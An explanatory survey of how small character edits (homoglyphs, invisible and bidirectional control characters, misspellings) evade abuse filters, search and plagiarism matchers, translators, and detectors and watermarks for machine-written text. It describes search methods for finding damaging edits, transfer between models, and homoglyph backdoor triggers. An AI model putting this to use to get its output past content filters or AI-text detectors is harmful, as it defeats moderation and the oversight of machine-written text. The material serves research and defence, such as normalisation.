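# Evading text classifiers and trackers with small character changes, by one user and by many at once

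## What a detector reads when a person reads a word

Changing a few characters of a text can make a computer program misclassify it while leaving it readable to people. Spammers do this to get past mail filters, some social media users do it to keep their posts from being removed, and some students do it to evade software that looks for copied or machine-written essays. It works because a computer stores text as a sequence of numbers, and different sequences can look the same, or nearly the same, on a screen. How much this affects a program depends partly on how the program handles those numbers, how many people make such changes, and whether the program's operator later trains it on the altered text.

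The earliest look-alike address that Boucher (2024) found, in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, dates from July 2000 and was used to deceive people. Someone registered the web address paypai.com and wrote the second i-sound letter, the i before the dot, as a capital I, which many fonts draw exactly like a small l. According to Techdirt's *Fake PayPal* (2000), the scammer emailed PayPal users that a large sum of money was waiting for them and linked to the false site, which collected their passwords. Half a year later, Sollitto (2001) of PayPal, in *Apparent spam scam using Paypal*, still called it perhaps the best known of the sites imitating PayPal. The computers involved correctly sent people to the address in the link. The reverse trick, deceiving a program with text that a person can still read, may be older. Users of 1980s bulletin boards wrote words with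 digits and symbols, by one theory to get past the operators' word filters. Spammers disguised words too. In 2018, Boucher reports, the developers of the mail filter SpamAssassin were discussing what to do about invisible characters in sextortion emails. Late that year, according to *Fall of Giants* (2021), the security team Avanan found phishing emails with such characters inside the links, which got them past Microsoft's protections for Office 365.

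### From number to shape

The Unicode standard, which nearly all modern software follows, gives every character a number called its code point. People write code points with "U+" in front, so the Latin small letter a is U+0061. Version 18.0 of the standard contains 172,808 characters, according to *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (Unicode Consortium, 2026), and because these come from so many scripts, some letters look alike. Russian has a small letter that looks just like the Latin a but has its own code point, U+0430, because it belongs to a different alphabet. Two characters that look the same, or nearly so, but have different code points are called homoglyphs.

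To store or send text, a computer converts its code points into bytes, most often with a scheme called UTF-8. In UTF-8, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a standard Cyrillic letter takes two, according to *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026). Replacing the Latin a in "planet" with the Cyrillic one therefore makes the word one byte longer.

To show the word to a person, Boucher explains, software turns the bytes back into code points, looks up the characters, applies any control characters and draws the shape that the font provides for each character. The reader sees only the drawn shapes. For a language model, software cuts the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and passes on each token's number in a fixed vocabulary rather than any drawn shape.

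| Stage | "planet", intact | "planet" with a Cyrillic a |
|---|---|---|
| Shape on the screen | planet | planet |
| Code points | U+0070, U+006C, U+0061, U+006E, U+0065, U+0074 | U+0070, U+006C, U+0430, U+006E, U+0065, U+0074 |
| Bytes (hexadecimal) | 70 6C 61 6E 65 74 | 70 6C D0 B0 6E 65 74 |
| Tokens (illustrative) | planet | pl, Cyrillic a, net |

The last row is only an illustration, because every tokenizer (the program that does the cutting) has its own vocabulary, but the fragments have a general cause. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that appears most often in a large sample of text. A frequent English word usually ends up as a single token. An English word with one Russian letter in the middle is so rare that the tokenizer doesn't build a token for it and splits it into several tokens instead.

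How a tokenizer splits a word depends mainly on how often the word's character sequences occurred in the text used to build the tokenizer, and less, if at all, on the extra byte. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* describes tokenizers trained on a more balanced mix of languages, which cut the ratio of Ukrainian to English tokens from 2.22 to 1.30, although every Ukrainian letter still took two bytes. A Cyrillic letter that is common in Russian words is unusual inside "planet" for almost any model.

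Older systems lost even more information. Many looked up whole words in a dictionary and, as Boucher describes, replaced any word they did not find with a single "unknown" entry, so they treated an altered insult the same as a random string of letters. A modern tokenizer at least keeps the fragments of the word. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) still attributes one current detector's weakness to a similar problem, in which homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones that the detector's learned statistics do not cover. This explanation is plausible and fits the paper's results, but a drop in scores alone cannot prove what happened inside the model.

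*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) pointed out that the neural systems of the time had no built-in notion of visual similarity. They treated characters as discrete units or gave each one random starting values, so a Latin a started no closer to its Cyrillic look-alike than to a q. Human readers in the same study were affected only mildly or not at all by look-alike substitutions. Models can learn some of these resemblances from text in which people use them, and the models of 2026 have trained on far more text than those of 2019, but they still have to learn each resemblance from examples.

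The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) focuses on human victims, who may find it very hard to tell apart two different character sequences, though a machine can always do so easily. That precision is a problem for a detector because it leads the detector to separate two spellings that it ought to treat as one word.

Character changes can also survive delivery to the reader. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible characters and homoglyphs both survived transmission over SMS and its newer replacement, RCS, and that the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

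### Trackers, classifiers and the threshold

A tracker counts or follows a word, hashtag, name or passage across a stream of texts. The simplest kind, a hashtag counter, compares code points, so it counts a post tagged "#planet" with a lookalike Cyrillic letter separately from the rest. A plagiarism matcher looks for passages that an essay shares with a library of earlier texts, and an altered letter can break a match in the middle. Boucher notes that some plagiarism products have checked for such lookalikes, called homoglyphs, since at least 2020. If a tracker doesn't correct for them, its failures are easy to predict because it only tests whether two strings are equal.

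A classifier gives a text a label or a score. An abuse filter might return "abusive, 0.97", and a detector of machine-written text returns a similar number for the chance that a language model wrote an essay. Here the effect of an edit is harder to foresee. A classifier weighs everything in the text together, so disguising one insult may remove most of the evidence from a five-word post and almost none from a long rant. ("Detector" covers both trackers and classifiers where the difference does not matter.)

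A score does nothing until the operator picks a threshold, the value at which the filter flags a post. Two figures then describe how well the filter does. Recall is the share of the posts it should catch that it does catch, and a false positive is a harmless post that it flags. Here are some invented numbers for a filter that goes through 1,000 posts, 100 of them abusive and 900 harmless:

| Threshold | Abusive posts flagged | Recall | False positives |
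|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 3 of 900 |
| 0.70 | 80 of 100 | 80% | 18 of 900 |
| 0.50 | 92 of 100 | 92% | 90 of 900 |

Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 catches 12 more abusive posts and flags 72 more harmless ones. As abuse gets rarer, a larger share of the flagged posts are harmless. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts were abusive, the middle threshold would catch 8 of them and flag about 20 harmless ones at the same 2% rate, so most of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. An operator whose filter misses abusive posts with altered spellings therefore cannot just keep lowering the threshold until it catches them.

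Suppose a filter has a threshold of 0.70, and someone changes one letter in a post that scores 0.97. If the score drops to 0.75, the filter still flags the post. If it drops to 0.60, the post gets through, though a filter with a threshold of 0.50 would have caught it. A drop in score is therefore an evasion only if it takes the post below the filter's threshold, and the average drop across many texts does not show how many of them fell below it.

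Real drops in the score can be much larger than that. Boucher gives an example from a study called "Bad Characters", in which a classifier rated an insulting sentence 96.8% toxic in its original form and 8.2% toxic after edits that left its appearance unchanged. No threshold in the table would catch the edited sentence. But the example was hand-picked, and the study used a search algorithm to look for the most effective places to put the edits, so it shows what is possible rather than what a typical user would achieve.

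### The kinds of edit

The most familiar edit is the visible misspelling. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024) divides typing errors into four types: inserting a letter, deleting one, substituting one for another, and swapping two neighbours. Replacing letters with digits is also a visible misspelling. Readers notice a misspelling and read on, but each one takes a little effort and too many make the text unreadable. Misspellings can pass as accidents because people often make typing errors. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) describes a division of attacks on this basis, with misspellings as "human-like" and homoglyphs as "non-human-like".

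The "planet" example uses look-alike substitution. How well the change hides depends on the font, and some pairs look alike only at a glance. Even the letters r and n side by side can pass for an m. *Stumbling Blocks* credits Gabrilovich and Gontmakher with introducing the idea to computer security in 2002, two years after the PayPal scam used a similar trick within the Latin alphabet.

An invisible character is a valid character that shows nothing on the screen. *Fall of Giants* counts 24 that an attacker could insert into a sentence. The reader sees an ordinary word, but the program receives one with an extra character inside it. Deleting all such characters would damage legitimate text, because some writing systems need them. The Unicode Consortium gives a Persian example in which the same six letters mean "names of" without an invisible non-joiner and "a letter" with one, because the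 character changes how the letters around it connect. Other invisible characters, called variation selectors, determine which form of a symbol appears. With version 18.0, the Consortium added recommendations for making improper uses of these selectors visible, explaining that sequences of them can be used to attack AI applications.

Unicode has control characters for mixing left-to-right text with right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic. A writer can use them to store characters in one order and display them in another. In Boucher's example, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234" but the stored digits are 4321, and a translation program produced a French sentence about account 4321. A writer can also insert extra letters, each followed by a backspace control character that removes it from view. The insult whose score fell from 96.8% to 8.2% contained edits of this sort.

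Unlike misspellings, edits to the encoding barely change what a reader sees, so an attacker can make many of them. Boucher contrasts this with pictures, where adding more disturbance eventually makes it visible, while a text with a hundred invisible characters looks the same as a text with one. However, these edits leave strong evidence. Anyone can make a typing error, but few people put a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word by accident, and a program that converts text to a standard form before the detector reads it (normalisation) can look for such letters.

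These edits all leave the word itself in place, whereas code words and paraphrases replace it. When someone writes "unalive" for "kill", the detector receives a different word, correctly encoded and intact. A rough test is whether changing characters back would recover the original. It would for "planet" with a foreign "a", but "unalive" has no altered characters to change back, so detecting it depends on knowing what speakers mean by it. Respellings by sound fall somewhere in between. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* stresses that visual substitution takes no linguistic knowledge beyond the single character, so it carries over easily to other languages and topics. A paraphrase takes some skill, and a code word works only among people who share it.

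### Fooling a detector and teaching it

Boucher distinguishes two ways of attacking a machine-learning system, and the distinction becomes important once more than one person is involved. One is evasion, which means changing an input so that a trained detector misses it. This leaves the detector unchanged, so it scores unaltered posts as it did before. The other is influencing training by getting chosen texts into the data the detector learns from.

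A Cyrillic letter can help text evade a model because the model has learned little or nothing about the word fragments the letter produces. The same letter can also be used to plant a backdoor, which depends on the model learning about those fragments. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) describes an attacker who puts homoglyphs into training texts so that the finished model treats the odd tokens as a trigger and responds as the attacker wants.

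If a filter is never retrained, one user's altered posts don't change how well another user's evade it, because the filter scores each post separately. The total that gets through can still be large if a thousand people alter their posts. Retraining lets one user's posts affect another's chances. If human reviewers find the altered posts and label them abusive, the filter learns to treat the odd spelling as a sign of abuse, and the trick gradually stops working, possibly even for people who never used it against the filter. If the operator instead treats every post the filter let through as harmless, the next version learns that the odd spelling is harmless. A dozen posts from one person among millions would rarely be enough to cause either result, but a large group's posts might be.

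## Why a few changed characters change the output

One altered word can get past both a hashtag counter and a neural abuse filter, but for different reasons. The reason determines how much of the surrounding text an edit disrupts and whether the user has to choose the edit carefully.

### Matching

A single changed code point breaks an exact match, whether in a search engine or a hashtag counter. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) searched Google for "The meaning of life" and got about 990 million results. Before disclosing the problem, they added 250 invisible characters to the phrase, which looked the same on screen, and got no results. Matching also fails when the page is altered and the query is intact. Their example is a dishonest company that alters characters in the bad news in its financial filings. Anyone who opens the filing can read the news, but an analyst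 who searches for the usual terms may never find it. In later work, *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used unusual encodings to control the results for particular queries on Google, Bing and an open-source search engine.

Some matchers avoid this all-or-nothing behaviour by comparing overlapping fragments. The word "planet" contains four fragments of three characters: pla, lan, ane and net. Replacing the Latin a with its Cyrillic look-alike breaks the three fragments that contain it, while replacing the t breaks only net. Inserting an invisible character between the a and the n breaks lan and ane, which span that point, and creates three new fragments that match nothing. In general, one substitution breaks at most n fragments of length n, and one insertion breaks at most n − 1.

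Substituting one character changes at most three three-character fragments, which affects a single word much more than a long text. A post of 100 characters has 98 such fragments, so at least 95 remain intact. This explains why, as *Hijacking Text Heritage* notes, methods that identify an author from character fragments tolerate grammatical errors and odd punctuation. Fragments made of whole words are more easily disrupted. A passage of 20 words contains 16 runs of five consecutive words, and changing four evenly spaced words can break every run. Four typing errors close together would leave many of the runs intact.

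### Tokens and representations

A neural classifier converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Training adjusts the vectors so that words with similar uses usually get similar ones. The classifier then combines the vectors into a representation of the whole text and computes the score from that. A character edit causes the first step to produce the wrong vectors, which the later steps then process normally.

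In older classifiers that treat every word outside their dictionary as "unknown", almost every misspelling has the same effect. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, note that about eight billion seven-letter strings are possible, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so a misspelling almost never produces another dictionary word. They found little difference between swaps, substitutions, deletions and insertions, though swaps did somewhat worse because each counts as two edits and uses up the edit allowance faster. Enlarging the dictionary from 5,000 to 20,000 words hardly helped the classifier.

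Models that cut words into pieces fail in more varied ways. An invisible character can split a word into shorter words. Boucher and colleagues gave an English-to-French model the sentence "And I think about my father", with one invisible character after "think" and another splitting "father" into "fat" and "her". The French output means roughly "And I think that the worry about my body fat worries her". The model had apparently received "fat" and "her" as separate words and translated both. With a single invisible character after the first letter of "about", the output contained the French words "un bout", presumably because the model had received "a bout".

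When a text contains reordered or hidden letters, the model processes the text as the computer stores it, not as the screen shows it. If a look-alike letter is already in the model's vocabulary, the word gets a vector that the model learned from very few examples.

Models that process single characters need no "unknown" entry, but a small edit can still move a word's vector close to those of other words. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) examined how one edit changed a word's vector in such a model. When they changed the c in "local" to an r, the nearest words were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was no longer among the closest five. Removing the first letter of "lowered" put it near "powered" and "empowered". They attribute this to the model producing a vector for any string, which crowds the vector space so that a small change can move one word close to another. They picked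 these examples because the original word had dropped out of the list, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

An edit can therefore remove evidence or supply false evidence. An "unknown" token mostly removes it, while a vector close to "powered" or a stray "fat" supplies information about a word that nobody wrote. Similarly, when Boucher and colleagues once entered "paypal" with a Cyrillic a, Google Translate returned the Russian word for "father".

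Either way, a few such tokens can give the whole text a representation unlike anything in the training data. The classifier still outputs a score, but training has done little to make that score sensible, and it is not necessarily low. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues found in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) that Perspective, Google's service for scoring abusive comments, gave most misspelled and random words a toxicity of 34%. That looks like a default for words the model did not know. It is below every threshold in the earlier table, but a more cautious operator could have set a threshold low enough to catch it.

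### How researchers find damaging edits

Random edits rarely change a classifier's verdict. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) altered 10% of the words in film reviews at random, which changed the verdict on 0.8% to 2.7% of the reviews, depending on the model and the set of reviews. The high success rates in this literature come from searching for edits that change the verdict.

To write the attacker's problem as a formula, let x be the original text, y its correct label, and F(x, y) the score that the classifier gives to that label. Let d(x, x′) be the number of edits that separate x from an altered text x′, and k the largest number allowed. The attacker wants to

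minimise F(x′, y) over all texts x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k.

For an abuse filter, y is "abusive", and the attacker succeeds if k edits push the score below the threshold. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of programs that check claims against evidence, uses an objective of this form with look-alike and invisible characters. In its experiments, the edits found by the search were often to names and main verbs, the words a claim depends on.

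The usual measure for d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) uses it to describe attacks on both characters and tokens. Limiting the distance does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same, because changing one letter can turn a word into a different word. If a text-to-image model then draws a different object, that output is correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues avoided this problem by barring any edit that produced a word in their vocabulary. Li and colleagues instead required the altered text to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by a separate language model.

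Nobody can simply try everything. A text of 100 letters allows 2,500 single substitutions from a 26-letter alphabet, and about 735 trillion combinations of five. The usual shortcut is to find out first which words the score depends on. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The hotel was dreadful and noisy" a score of 0.95 for "negative". A program removes one word at a time and records the new score (the numbers here are invented):

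| Word removed | Score for "negative" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| hotel | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| noisy | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| dreadful | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The program then tries several altered spellings of "dreadful", keeps the one that lowers the score most, and moves on to "noisy". It stops when the verdict changes or the allowance runs out. Gao and colleagues' program DeepWordBug uses a closely related method, one version of which replaces each word with "unknown" instead of removing it. The ranking takes relatively few queries because their number grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

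An attack's success depends on both which word it changes and how it changes it. DeepWordBug picks an important word and misspells it at random, whereas TextBugger tries five kinds of change and keeps the most damaging one. Li and colleagues, who built TextBugger, ran both programs on ten sentiment services and models. DeepWordBug changed the classification of 9.5% to 79.6% of long film reviews, and TextBugger changed 65.7% to 100%. One of TextBugger's five changes replaces a whole word with a similar one, so not all of its success comes from character edits.

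### What the attacker can see

The search above needs only the classifier's scores. Someone with a copy of the model can do better, because calculus can replace much of the trial and error. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the fact that a character model receives each letter as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows which letter it is. One backward pass through the model gives the slope of its loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, for every position in every row. That includes the positions of letters that the text does not contain. The estimated effect of replacing the letter a with the letter b at some place is then

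rise in loss ≈ (slope for b) − (slope for a).

For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 26 letters, testing every one-letter substitution takes 5,000 runs of the model. Estimating their effects from the model's gradients takes one forward run and one backward run. These estimates are approximate because gradients describe the effect of very small changes, and replacing a letter is a larger change. The program therefore keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts and recalculates the gradients after each edit.

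One attack on a classifier that sorted news items into four categories could change at most 10% of the characters in each item. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when success required the classifier to give the wrong category a score of at least 0.9. When a score of 0.5 was enough, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. The edits barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy was 85.71% on the altered items and 87.49% on the originals. In one example, replacing the d in "mood" with a capital P changed the label of an item about a South African township from "World" at 57% to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. The classifier was already unsure about this item, which probably made it an easy target.

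Full access to a model helps only if the attacker uses it well. Gao and colleagues also tested a method that used this access to rank words by the size of their slopes. It reduced a word-based classifier's accuracy by an average of 16% of its original value, while their best score-only ranking reduced it by 68%. They concluded that the slope is a poor measure of how much a word matters. Ebrahimi and colleagues did much better with slopes, perhaps because they used them to choose the replacement letter as well as the place, and kept updating them.

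A user of a real platform usually sees only whether a post stays up, not slopes or scores, but an attack can work almost as well with that information as with scores. Boucher and colleagues attacked a model that labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither, and tried to make it give a label they chose. With five edits, they succeeded in up to 80.0% of cases when they could see the scores and up to 79.6% when they could see only the label. (With no edits, the figure should be about a third, because one of the three target labels is always correct.) With fewer edits, the lack of scores lowered their success rate slightly more.

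An attacker with no access to the target classifier can still look for edits that fool another model and try them on the target. Researchers call it transfer when the same edits fool both. Gao and colleagues altered texts to fool one word-based classifier, then fed them to others with a different structure or different word vectors. The accuracy of those classifiers fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. The models were all closely related and trained for the same task, which probably helped. Boucher and colleagues also found transfer between less closely related systems. Sentences altered to confuse Google Translate also confused Microsoft's translation service, and vice versa. Edits probably transfer because two classifiers for the same task should depend on many of the same words, and neither is likely to have seen much of the altered spelling.

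### One to five invisible edits

The older attacks left visible misspellings. Boucher and colleagues tested how far an attacker could get without changing what the reader sees. They used the four kinds of hidden edit described in the previous section: invisible characters, look-alikes, changes of order and deleted letters. They tried these on five open models from Facebook, IBM and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and on three commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translator and Perspective. The tasks were translation, abuse detection, judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding names in text, and recognising emotion.

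They could query each model as often as they liked but could not look inside it. For each sentence, their program generated 32 random sets of edits, then combined and altered the better ones for up to ten rounds, so it tried a few hundred versions. It repeated this for each allowance from zero to five edits. In this study, an edit could be one invisible character, a letter with its backspace (two characters), or a change of order (ten characters). The insult whose toxicity score fell from 96.8% to 8.2% used all five edits, each a hidden letter with its backspace.

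The authors concluded that a single edit can significantly reduce the performance of a vulnerable model and that three can make most models useless. Their sentence about the father shows what such a decline looks like. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation, with 100 for a perfect match:

| Invisible characters | BLEU score | French output |
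|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | correct |
| 1 | 19.3 | an added phrase with "un bout" |
| 2 | 12.4 | a sentence about body fat |
| 3 | 1.9 | an unrelated remark about people's souls |
| 4 | 1.9 | mostly one word, repeated |
| 5 | 0.9 | mostly one word, repeated |

This is one hand-picked sentence, and BLEU scores fall sharply on short sentences because a few wrong words remove most of the overlap. Still, the first edit caused most of the drop, which fits the idea that one broken word in a short text can be enough to change the output.

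IBM's abuse detector performed up to 75% worse on 250 toxic comments after letters were replaced with look-alikes, reordered or deleted. Perspective, tested on 50 comments, also got worse as the number of such edits grew. With five edits, attacks succeeded in up to 90.2% of cases against the name finder and up to 79.2% against the emotion classifier. The 90.2% figure is based on a lenient measure, which counts an attack as successful if at least one token in the output received the label the attacker wanted.

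Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's detector, the name finder or the emotion classifier. The authors suggest that the models' training data included such characters or, more likely, that their tokenizers discarded them. If the tokenizers did discard them, routine text processing blocked this whole category of attack, perhaps without anyone intending it as a defence.

The study also compared hidden edits with five earlier methods, including DeepWordBug and TextBugger. With ten edits, the hidden ones did about as well as the visible ones, so the only advantage of hiding edits was that it removed the limit on their number.

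### Perspective since 2017, and newer models

In the original attack on Perspective, Hosseini and colleagues took nine abusive phrases from the service's demonstration website and altered the abusive words by hand, doubling or swapping letters or adding dots or spaces. The edits lowered the phrases' scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. Perspective coped fairly well when the researchers misspelled the abusive words at random, so the nine results show edits that worked, not the average effect of a typing error. The service also made the opposite error. When the researchers inserted "not" or otherwise negated the insult, the scores mostly stayed above 70%, which suggests that single words strongly influenced the result.

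Later papers disagree about whether Perspective has improved since then, and they examine different problems. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) credits it with great progress within three years, but is discussing harmless comments that scored as toxic because they mentioned a race, religion or gender. Google's team published a new model in 2022. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found what they call troubling shortcomings, though their own benchmark tests meaning more than spelling. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports a check that found no significant improvement since the 2017 tests, then concentrates on negation. The 50 comments from 2021 are better evidence about character edits than any of these, but they are five years old.

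Newer evidence from other systems suggests that the weakness has shrunk but not disappeared. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* tested look-alikes on a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and 13% of the texts evaded it when 5% of their characters were replaced. The largest current language models have learned to recognise many look-alikes. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) sought to alter exam questions so that students could read them but chatbots could not, and found that most popular models silently restored the original character in many cases. The researchers had to question the models about individual characters to find ones that worked, such as a variant of the digit 7 that most of the models failed to recognise. This is much harder than in 2018, when almost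 any misspelling worked. Because the researchers selected the characters that models failed on, their result does not show how many such characters remain.

### From the laboratory to a platform

Success rates of 90% or 100% would be alarming if they described what happens to ordinary posts. For several reasons they probably don't.

Most of these attacks require querying the classifier hundreds of times about the same text. Boucher and colleagues assumed unlimited queries, but limited their tests of the commercial translators to 20 sentences and three rounds because of the cost. Li and colleagues note that the services limit free use. On a social network, each query may be a public post, and the user could lose the account after a few dozen removed posts in a row. Labels work almost as well as scores, but that does not help much here because the attacker still needs just as many queries.

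The texts are often short as well, so a handful of edits can change a large share of them. The inputs that Boucher and colleagues sent to Microsoft had fewer than 50 characters, so five edits came to more than one for every ten characters. Gao and colleagues allowed 30 edits per text, each in a different word. Their spam emails had about 190 words, but their news items had only about 41, so the attack could alter nearly three quarters of the words in a typical item. Accuracy on the news items fell from 90.5% to as low as 21.3%, which is worse than guessing among four categories, though human readers might have done poorly on them too. The same number of random edits left accuracy at 89.3%. That is surprisingly high if those edits also changed most of the words, so the comparison should be treated with some caution.

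However, Li and colleagues found that longer reviews were about as easy to attack as short ones. Their program could change more words in a longer review, though it rarely needed to change many. Against Amazon's service, it changed the classification every time by altering 1.2% of the words in reviews that averaged 216 words, or about three words per review. A fixed number of edits has less effect on a long text, but length matters little when an attacker can choose how many edits to make.

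Some of the edits would not reach the classifier on many platforms. Most systems leave out deleted text, such as the hidden letters in the insult, when someone copies and pastes, so the attacker generally has to send the raw code to the classifier directly. That is easy with a programming interface and much harder in an app with a text box. Many of the tests also sent the altered text straight to a model with no step to clean it up first. Three models were immune to invisible characters, which shows how much such a step can change the result. The tests of commercial services are also old, and the companies whose services TextBugger tested told the researchers that they would fix the problems in their next versions.

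In other respects the laboratory results underestimate how well these attacks work. Boucher and colleagues describe theirs as a lower bound, since a longer search would probably find better edits, and a real attacker has no reason to stop at five invisible changes. Not every user has to do the searching, either. Hosseini and colleagues noticed that an edit that disguised a word in one phrase usually disguised it in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of working spellings. Someone who copies a spelling from it needs no queries, no access to the model and no understanding of how it works.

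## Detectors of machine-written text

Changing one word can be enough to get past an abuse filter, which may depend on a single insult, but a detector of machine-written text doesn't depend on any one word. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* describes a program that tried to evade one of these detectors by swapping words for likely alternatives, keeping whichever swap lowered the score most. On 49 of 50 texts, it found no swap worth making. Three rounds of rewriting by another language model, with instructions to sound human, got only 5% of the texts past the detector. Replacing a fifth of the characters with look-alikes got 41% past it, although every word still looked the same to a reader. The detector seems to use evidence from the whole text, which character edits can disrupt in many places at once.

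### What the detectors measure

Most detectors measure how closely a text resembles known machine writing, how predictable its tokens are, or how often it contains tokens that a watermark makes more likely.

To build a trained classifier, developers collect texts by people and by language models and adjust a model until its scores separate the two groups. Many have started from RoBERTa. In *SilverSpeak*, Creo and Pudasaini (2024) examined one of these, ArguGPT, which detects machine-written arguments. They removed the final part, which computes the score, and plotted the average vector of each text in two dimensions. Unaltered abstracts of academic papers formed two clusters, one human and one machine-written. When look-alikes replaced 10% of the characters, both kinds of abstract fell into a third cluster, in a region ArguGPT's training had not covered. A two-dimensional plot distorts distances,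 so it can't show how far the texts moved, but the mixing is consistent with ArguGPT labelling every altered text human.

A probability test needs no labelled examples. A language model assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it, and machine-written text tends to contain more of the tokens that a model finds likely. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ))

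Here N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability of token number i. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.25 each give a perplexity of 4, which is equivalent to four equally likely choices at each token. Suppose a look-alike letter breaks one of the ten into three fragments with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.1 (invented numbers). The unlikely fragments raise the perplexity to about 10.8, and a detector that flags low perplexity would then rate the text as more human. Machine-written text often needs only a small rise in perplexity to score like human writing. In a sample of 200 texts, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* found an average perplexity of 30.2 for machine writing and 40.0 for human writing, with a wide overlap. Detectors such as Binoculars and DetectGPT use more refined comparisons, but they also start from token probabilities.

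A watermark test works only if the company running the language model has prepared for it. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding token together determine which tokens in the vocabulary count as "green", and the model's software makes those slightly more likely. The detector later repeats the calculation and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green and chance alone would make a share γ of them green, the score is

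z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks*, a look-alike in the middle of a token typically splits it into at least three. It also changes the key for the token that follows, so four positions end up green only by chance. Replacing the whole token with a synonym spoils two positions, the token itself and the next one. Here is what that does to an invented text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, if the 25 altered words are not next to each other:

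| Text | Tokens | Green | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 200 | 140 | 100 | 5.66 |
| 25 words replaced by synonyms | 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.24 |
| 25 words with one look-alike each | 250 | 155 | 125 | 3.79 |

At a threshold of 4, which unmarked text would exceed about once in 30,000 times, the detector still catches the text with synonyms but misses the one with look-alikes. The difference is smaller than "four positions instead of two" suggests, because both edits leave 30 more green tokens than chance would produce. The look-alikes do more damage only because the extra fragments add noise.

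### Three classifiers, three results

The best-known and most extreme measurement comes from *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (Wolff and Wolff, 2020), which tested a RoBERTa classifier on 5,000 texts by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Replacing every instance of two common vowels with look-alikes cut the classifier's recall from 97.44% to 0.26%. Those vowels make up roughly a fifth of the letters in ordinary English, but a much lighter edit caused most of the same drop. Replacing only 1.5% of the characters, using the most effective pair of letters, reduced recall to 13.57%, and even the least effective letter listed reduced it to 42.25%.

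They think the classifier had learned to recognise GPT-2's writing but not human writing. Text with Russian letters scattered through English words resembles neither, and the classifier labelled it human because it did not look like GPT-2's. They also tested the edits on 20 texts with another detector, GROVER, which confidently labelled 19 of them machine-written before the edits and 3 afterwards.

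Creo and Pudasaini tested seven detectors, including a watermark test, on up to four collections of text each. Every collection held 1,000 human and 1,000 machine-written texts. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The average was 0.64 on unaltered text, 0.17 with 5% of the characters replaced and −0.01 with every replaceable character replaced. ArguGPT caught nothing at all from 5% upwards. Binoculars had caught between 78% and 94% of the machine-written texts, depending on the collection, and at 5% it caught between 8% and 24%. (The paper's appendix seems to have swapped the columns for recall and precision, because the printed values would otherwise be impossible. These figures correct for that.)

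A coefficient of zero can also mean that a detector flagged everything, since Creo and Pudasaini altered the human texts as well as the machine-written ones. Two of the seven detectors, Ghostbuster and DetectGPT, nearly did so. On news articles, Ghostbuster caught 94% of the machine-written texts before the edits, 63% with 5% of the characters replaced and 98% with 10% replaced. With 20% replaced, it flagged almost everything, including the altered human texts. DetectGPT showed a similar pattern. Against these two, replacing too many characters with look-alikes could therefore make a text more likely to be caught than replacing a few.

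*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, from October 2026, repeated the look-alike test on another RoBERTa classifier. The paper reports that 13% of texts evaded it at 5% substitution, 32% at 10%, 40% at 15%, and 41% at both 20% and 30%. Converting the look-alikes back to Latin letters before classification cut the 41% to 2%.

| Study | RoBERTa classifier | Characters replaced | Machine-written texts caught |
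|---|---|---|---|
| Wolff and Wolff | trained on GPT-2's writing | none | 97.44% |
| | | 1.5% | 13.57% |
| | | all of two vowels | 0.26% |
| Creo and Pudasaini | ArguGPT | none | 26% to 96% |
| | | 5% or more | 0% |
| *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* | trained on a collection called M4 | none | 100% |
| | | 5% | 87% |
| | | 20% or 30% | 59% |

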